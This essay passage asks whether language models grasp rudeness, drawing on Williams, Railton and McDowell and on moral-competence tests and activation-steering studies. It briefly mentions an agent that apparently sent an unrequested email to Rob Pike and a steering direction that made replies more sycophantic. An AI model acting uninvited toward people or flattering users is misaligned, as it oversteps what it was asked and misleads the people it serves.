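On the least demanding view, having the concept of rudeness means applying it reliably to new cases. People accept that a girl of eight understands "rude" once she can tell that her brother was rude to a guest and the dog wasn't. The view is more convincing if applying the concept includes more than giving verdicts. Someone who understands the word also knows that a rude act usually calls for an apology, that an emergency can excuse it and that people can be rude by accident. A model that classified acts correctly but didn't infer that a rude guest has reason to apologise would be missing much of what the word means.

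Other philosophers think that someone who uses an evaluative word must also see the point of the evaluation. For rudeness, that means understanding why people mind. A man who had memorised a book of etiquette might give the same verdicts as a woman who notices when hosts feel slighted, but their verdicts could differ over a guest wearing camera glasses, which the book doesn't mention. Someone who thinks reliable use is enough can accept this difference between them, because it shows in how they apply the word. The views conflict only over a person who gets every new case right, gives sensible reasons and still misses the point, and it is hard to describe such a person convincingly.

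A stronger requirement is that people who judge something rude must be moved by that judgment, at least a little. A teenager who says "I know it was rude, and I don't care" seems to be a counterexample. He may have chosen his remark because it was rude, which takes a good understanding of the word. A defender could answer that he surely minds when other people are rude to him, and that he wouldn't fully understand the word if no slight had ever bothered him. Requiring only that a slight has bothered him at some time is a weaker condition and harder to refute, and a language model may well fail it.

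### An observer who doesn't share the concept

Bernard Williams imagined an observer studying a society whose thick concepts he doesn't share. To follow how its people use such a word, he has to imagine how things look to someone with their values. He can then report how they use it, predict what they will say about new cases and even join in their discussions. But he doesn't adopt the concept, much as an anthropologist can learn what a village counts as witchcraft without believing in witches. McDowell's outsider, by contrast, doesn't try to understand the community's outlook.

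A language model seems to be in a similar position when it explains why an Akan host expects guests to ask before leaving. It learned about the custom from people who follow it or have studied it, and it can apply the custom without having been a guest.

The comparison is inexact because Williams's observer has manners of his own. He knows how it feels to be slighted in his own society, which presumably helps him imagine how the host feels about a sudden exit. A model's values, if it has any, come from post-training and from the same text it learned everyone else's values from. It may not hold any society's manners as its own while it observes the others.

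Williams thought that insiders who use their concepts carefully can know that the concepts apply. The observer can see that they are right, but he can't make the same statement himself. If models are observers, "her host would call that rude" describes their position accurately, while "that was rude" overstates it. A user who only wants to know whether to apologise would probably do the same thing after either answer.

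### Sensitivity without feelings

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, thinks an artificial system could reliably detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately without having human feelings.

He compares this with translation. A program that has never felt nostalgia could still learn to translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "Where are the snows of previous years?" Similarly, a system could work out what people feel from how they behave, and give weight to what they want, without reliving their experience.

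Railton suggests that general learning methods might let an AI system extract ethical structure from human interaction, as they already extract grammar from text. He draws on research on infants. Children receive little explicit teaching in grammar, but they hear a lot of speech, form expectations about it and adjust them when something surprises them. They learn about people in much the same way. By nine months they can infer someone's goal from her behaviour, and they watch how adults treat one another as well as how adults treat them. Children of three or four will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful.

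He published this before chatbots became common, and their results on everyday norms fit his suggestion fairly well. The comparison with infants has limits, though, because a child who grabs a toy sees the other child cry, whereas a model in pre-training only reads about such scenes.

Besides detection, Railton also requires a system to give other people's goals weight for their own sake when it decides what to do. A model that could tell which strangers would resent an email, but sent it to them anyway, would fail his standard even if all its verdicts were correct. So tests of verdicts cover only half of what he means by sensitivity.

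### Can examples teach good judgement?

Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that learning from examples is not enough to give a machine practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis* and distinguished from good habits. A person with good habits wants to do the right thing and usually does it in familiar situations. A person with practical wisdom can also tell when a rule should be broken and what to do instead. Groff and Symons call good habits alone "nice teenager level" morality, a comparison they borrow from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could reach this level.

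They deny that a machine could go further. A trained system generalises from its examples or follows the rules it was given, and in their view acting wisely is neither of these things. They think the rule for acting wisely is short, "do what the wise person would do", but doesn't help anyone who can't already tell what that is. When the truth would hurt a friend, for instance, a wise person has to decide whether honesty or kindness matters more on this occasion, and she also considers how a lie would affect trust among a wider group.

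Part of this argument is true by definition. If wisdom can't be generalisation from examples, no trained system has it, however good its judgement. But the system's verdicts could still be as good as a wise person's. Groff and Symons would also need to show that human wisdom isn't a sophisticated way of generalising from experience. Aristotle's own view that the young lack wisdom gives some reason to suspect that it is. Their main example of a machine's limits, a 2022 Google DeepMind chatbot called Sparrow, was trained on 19 rules and couldn't decide between them when they conflicted, which is weak evidence about current models.

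A nice teenager has good enough judgement for most questions about manners. She knows it is rude to interrupt a speech at a funeral. It takes more judgement to see that someone should interrupt when the speaker is drunk and humiliating the widow.

A related argument starts from McDowell's claim that no set of rules can capture a moral outlook. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (2025), a chapter in a volume on Wittgenstein and AI edited by Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, explains why people resist the claim. Acting rationally means acting consistently towards some end, and people naturally assume that acting consistently requires following a rule. McDowell credits Wittgenstein with showing that this assumption is a prejudice.

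If McDowell is right, a developer who tries to program good manners as a list of rules will fail. But his argument also means that being unable to state the rule is no reason to doubt that a network trained on cases grasps the concept, since people can't state the rule either.

### Perhaps people complete patterns too

Critics often object that a language model merely continues patterns in text. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people do something very similar. On their theory, a person decides how to behave by completing a pattern that answers the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" For example, she lowers her voice in a cinema without calculating the costs and benefits, because that is what people like her do there.

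The theory separates explicit norms, which people can put into words, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. A person follows an explicit norm by keeping it in mind, roughly as a model follows an instruction in its prompt. People learn implicit norms through experience and store them in long-term memory, which is more like how training adjusts a model's internal numbers. This distinction would explain why people enforce manners consistently but often struggle to say what was wrong with an act.

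If Leibo and colleagues are right, the objection that a model "only completes patterns" is no reason to deny that it has the concept. But their theory can't show that models understand manners as people do, because it starts from the assumption that people have something like a language model in their heads. The main rival theories are that people maximise some reward, and the researchers argue that their own explains the same facts more simply. Even if it does, people and models could still differ in other ways, such as whether a slight hurts them.

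The words "a person such as I" may also help explain the email to Rob Pike. Whether an act is appropriate depends on who does it, and the agent may have completed a pattern that is appropriate for a grateful programmer but not for a machine.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Whatever understanding turns out to be, researchers can test whether a model's verdicts depend on the facts that justify them. Julia Haas and colleagues set out how to do this in a 2026 paper in Nature. Their aim is to test moral competence, not just the moral performance of giving acceptable answers. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where the co-author Joshua May teaches, describes the tests they propose:

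- Ask questions unlike any in the training text, so that a model can't repeat published answers. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- Put the same case in different words and formats. In one earlier study, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.
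- Change some details that matter and some that don't. Deceiving one's spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday.
- Develop separate tests for different cultures, possibly through a global initiative.

Changing details is the most useful of these for rudeness, because it can expose a correct answer given for a bad reason. In the taarof test, for instance, matched scenes with men and women showed that gender influenced GPT-4o's replies when it shouldn't have.

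May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. All the proposed tests measure behaviour, so a model that passed them would satisfy people who think using the concept reliably is enough to grasp it. Someone who thinks that grasping it also requires caring about slights would want other evidence.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgements. Kilov and colleagues had shown what this can miss in an earlier paper, *Discerning What Matters* (2025), which compared models and people on five dimensions of moral competence, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the models generally did better than non-experts on ethical stories from published datasets, and GPT-4o was significantly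 ahead on four of the five dimensions. The researchers then wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. On these stories, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to pick out the relevant features fell sharply.

The likely explanation is that the writer of a short test story has already done some of the judging by leaving out irrelevant details. A real account of a dinner might describe the seating plan, the wine and the traffic, and mention the slight to the host only in passing. But the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the irrelevant details rather than the neutral wording or the novelty. The models tested are also several generations old.

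### Looking for the concept inside a model

A model's answers might depend on the right facts for reasons that test questions can't reveal, so some researchers examine its internal states directly. As a model reads a text, its state at each layer of the network is a list of thousands of numbers. Subtracting the average state for normal acts from the average state for taboo acts, for example, gives a direction in the space of possible states. Researchers can measure how far a new description's state lies along that direction. They can also steer the model, which means adding the direction to its state to change its answer, as Sauter and Schirmer did with their dilemmas.

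Little published work seems to look for rudeness itself in this way. The nearest studies concern moral categories and breaches of social norms.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in 14 models. The researchers used breaches of social convention, the category closest to rudeness, mainly as a comparison group. The directions already existed in models that had only been pre-trained, and they helped identify which Reddit posts people had labelled with each concern. Some helped only slightly. The lowest reported threshold was ranking a relevant post above a comparison post more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

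Steering had clearer effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, adding more of a direction steadily raised the model's score for that concern on a questionnaire about values. But the questionnaire measures general attitudes, and a model that scores higher on loyalty won't necessarily give a different verdict on whether a particular friend was disloyal.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured how such directions relate to one another. The average cosine between six moral directions was 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. So models seem to represent moral concerns as related but distinct. Directions for moral dilemmas were partly made up of the directions for the two conflicting concerns, but most of their variation was specific to the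 conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension rather than an already settled judgement. Nobody appears to have tested whether manners work the same way, but if they do, a model reading about a guest's white lie may represent both the dishonesty and the kindness before forming a verdict.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for rudeness and also the most discouraging. It used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour in the same setting can be taboo, normal or expected depending on further circumstances. The researchers computed directions in four small models while A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. Steering towards "expected" made the models favour C. The researchers then kept the directions fixed and reassigned the letters. If a direction carried the meaning "expected",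 steering along it should have made the models favour the new letter for "expected".

| What A, B and C stood for | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
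| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The numbers are averages over the models and three kinds of steering (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected). They measure how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the answer it steered away from. In every reassignment, the effect of steering followed the letter more than the meaning. A component with about 15% of the directions' squared length accounted for 96% of the effect on the letters, and removing it didn't strengthen the effect on the meaning. If only the original letters had been tested, steering would have appeared to change the models' judgment of what was taboo.

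On Social Chemistry 101, the main source of Delphi's training data, steering followed the meaning in all five reassignments. This is more encouraging, but it calls for caution because the test differed from the NormBank one in two ways. NormBank kept the behaviour fixed, while the Social Chemistry pairs compared different acts, so the direction may partly reflect how pleasant the wording is. Gao and colleagues also steered at a middle layer for Social Chemistry and at a later one for NormBank, and the preference for letters on NormBank appeared only in the later layers.

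Multiple-choice tests of steering may also be a poor guide to what a chatbot writes. The researchers retested published steering directions on two older Llama models. A direction for sycophancy made free replies more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score, while a direction for refusing requests had a large effect on multiple-choice answers and none on free replies.

Research on politeness has a different gap, because it often concerns wording. In *T-FIX* (2025), experts checked a language model's ratings of explanations for why a remark was polite. They generally agreed with it about "please" and "thank you", but thought it gave too much credit to phrases such as "I think" and "could you", which aren't always polite. The model also treated a "we" that referred to an institution as a sign of solidarity. A direction based on such phrases might detect courteous language but miss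 that a courteously worded email was an insult.

A better experiment would use pairs of neutral stories that differ in one fact, such as whether the guest had arranged with her host to leave quietly at nine. Researchers would compute the direction before the model was given any answer options, then use it to steer the model and read the free-form replies. If the direction represented rudeness, strengthening it should make the model more likely to answer that the host felt slighted and that the guest should apologise, but shouldn't change its answer about whether she took her coat.

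Even a clear success wouldn't rule out that the model is Williams's observer, since an observer also needs some way to track what people call rude. It would be stronger evidence that the model grasps the concept if the same direction became active while the model was writing an email that nobody had asked it to judge, and if weakening that direction made the email ruder.
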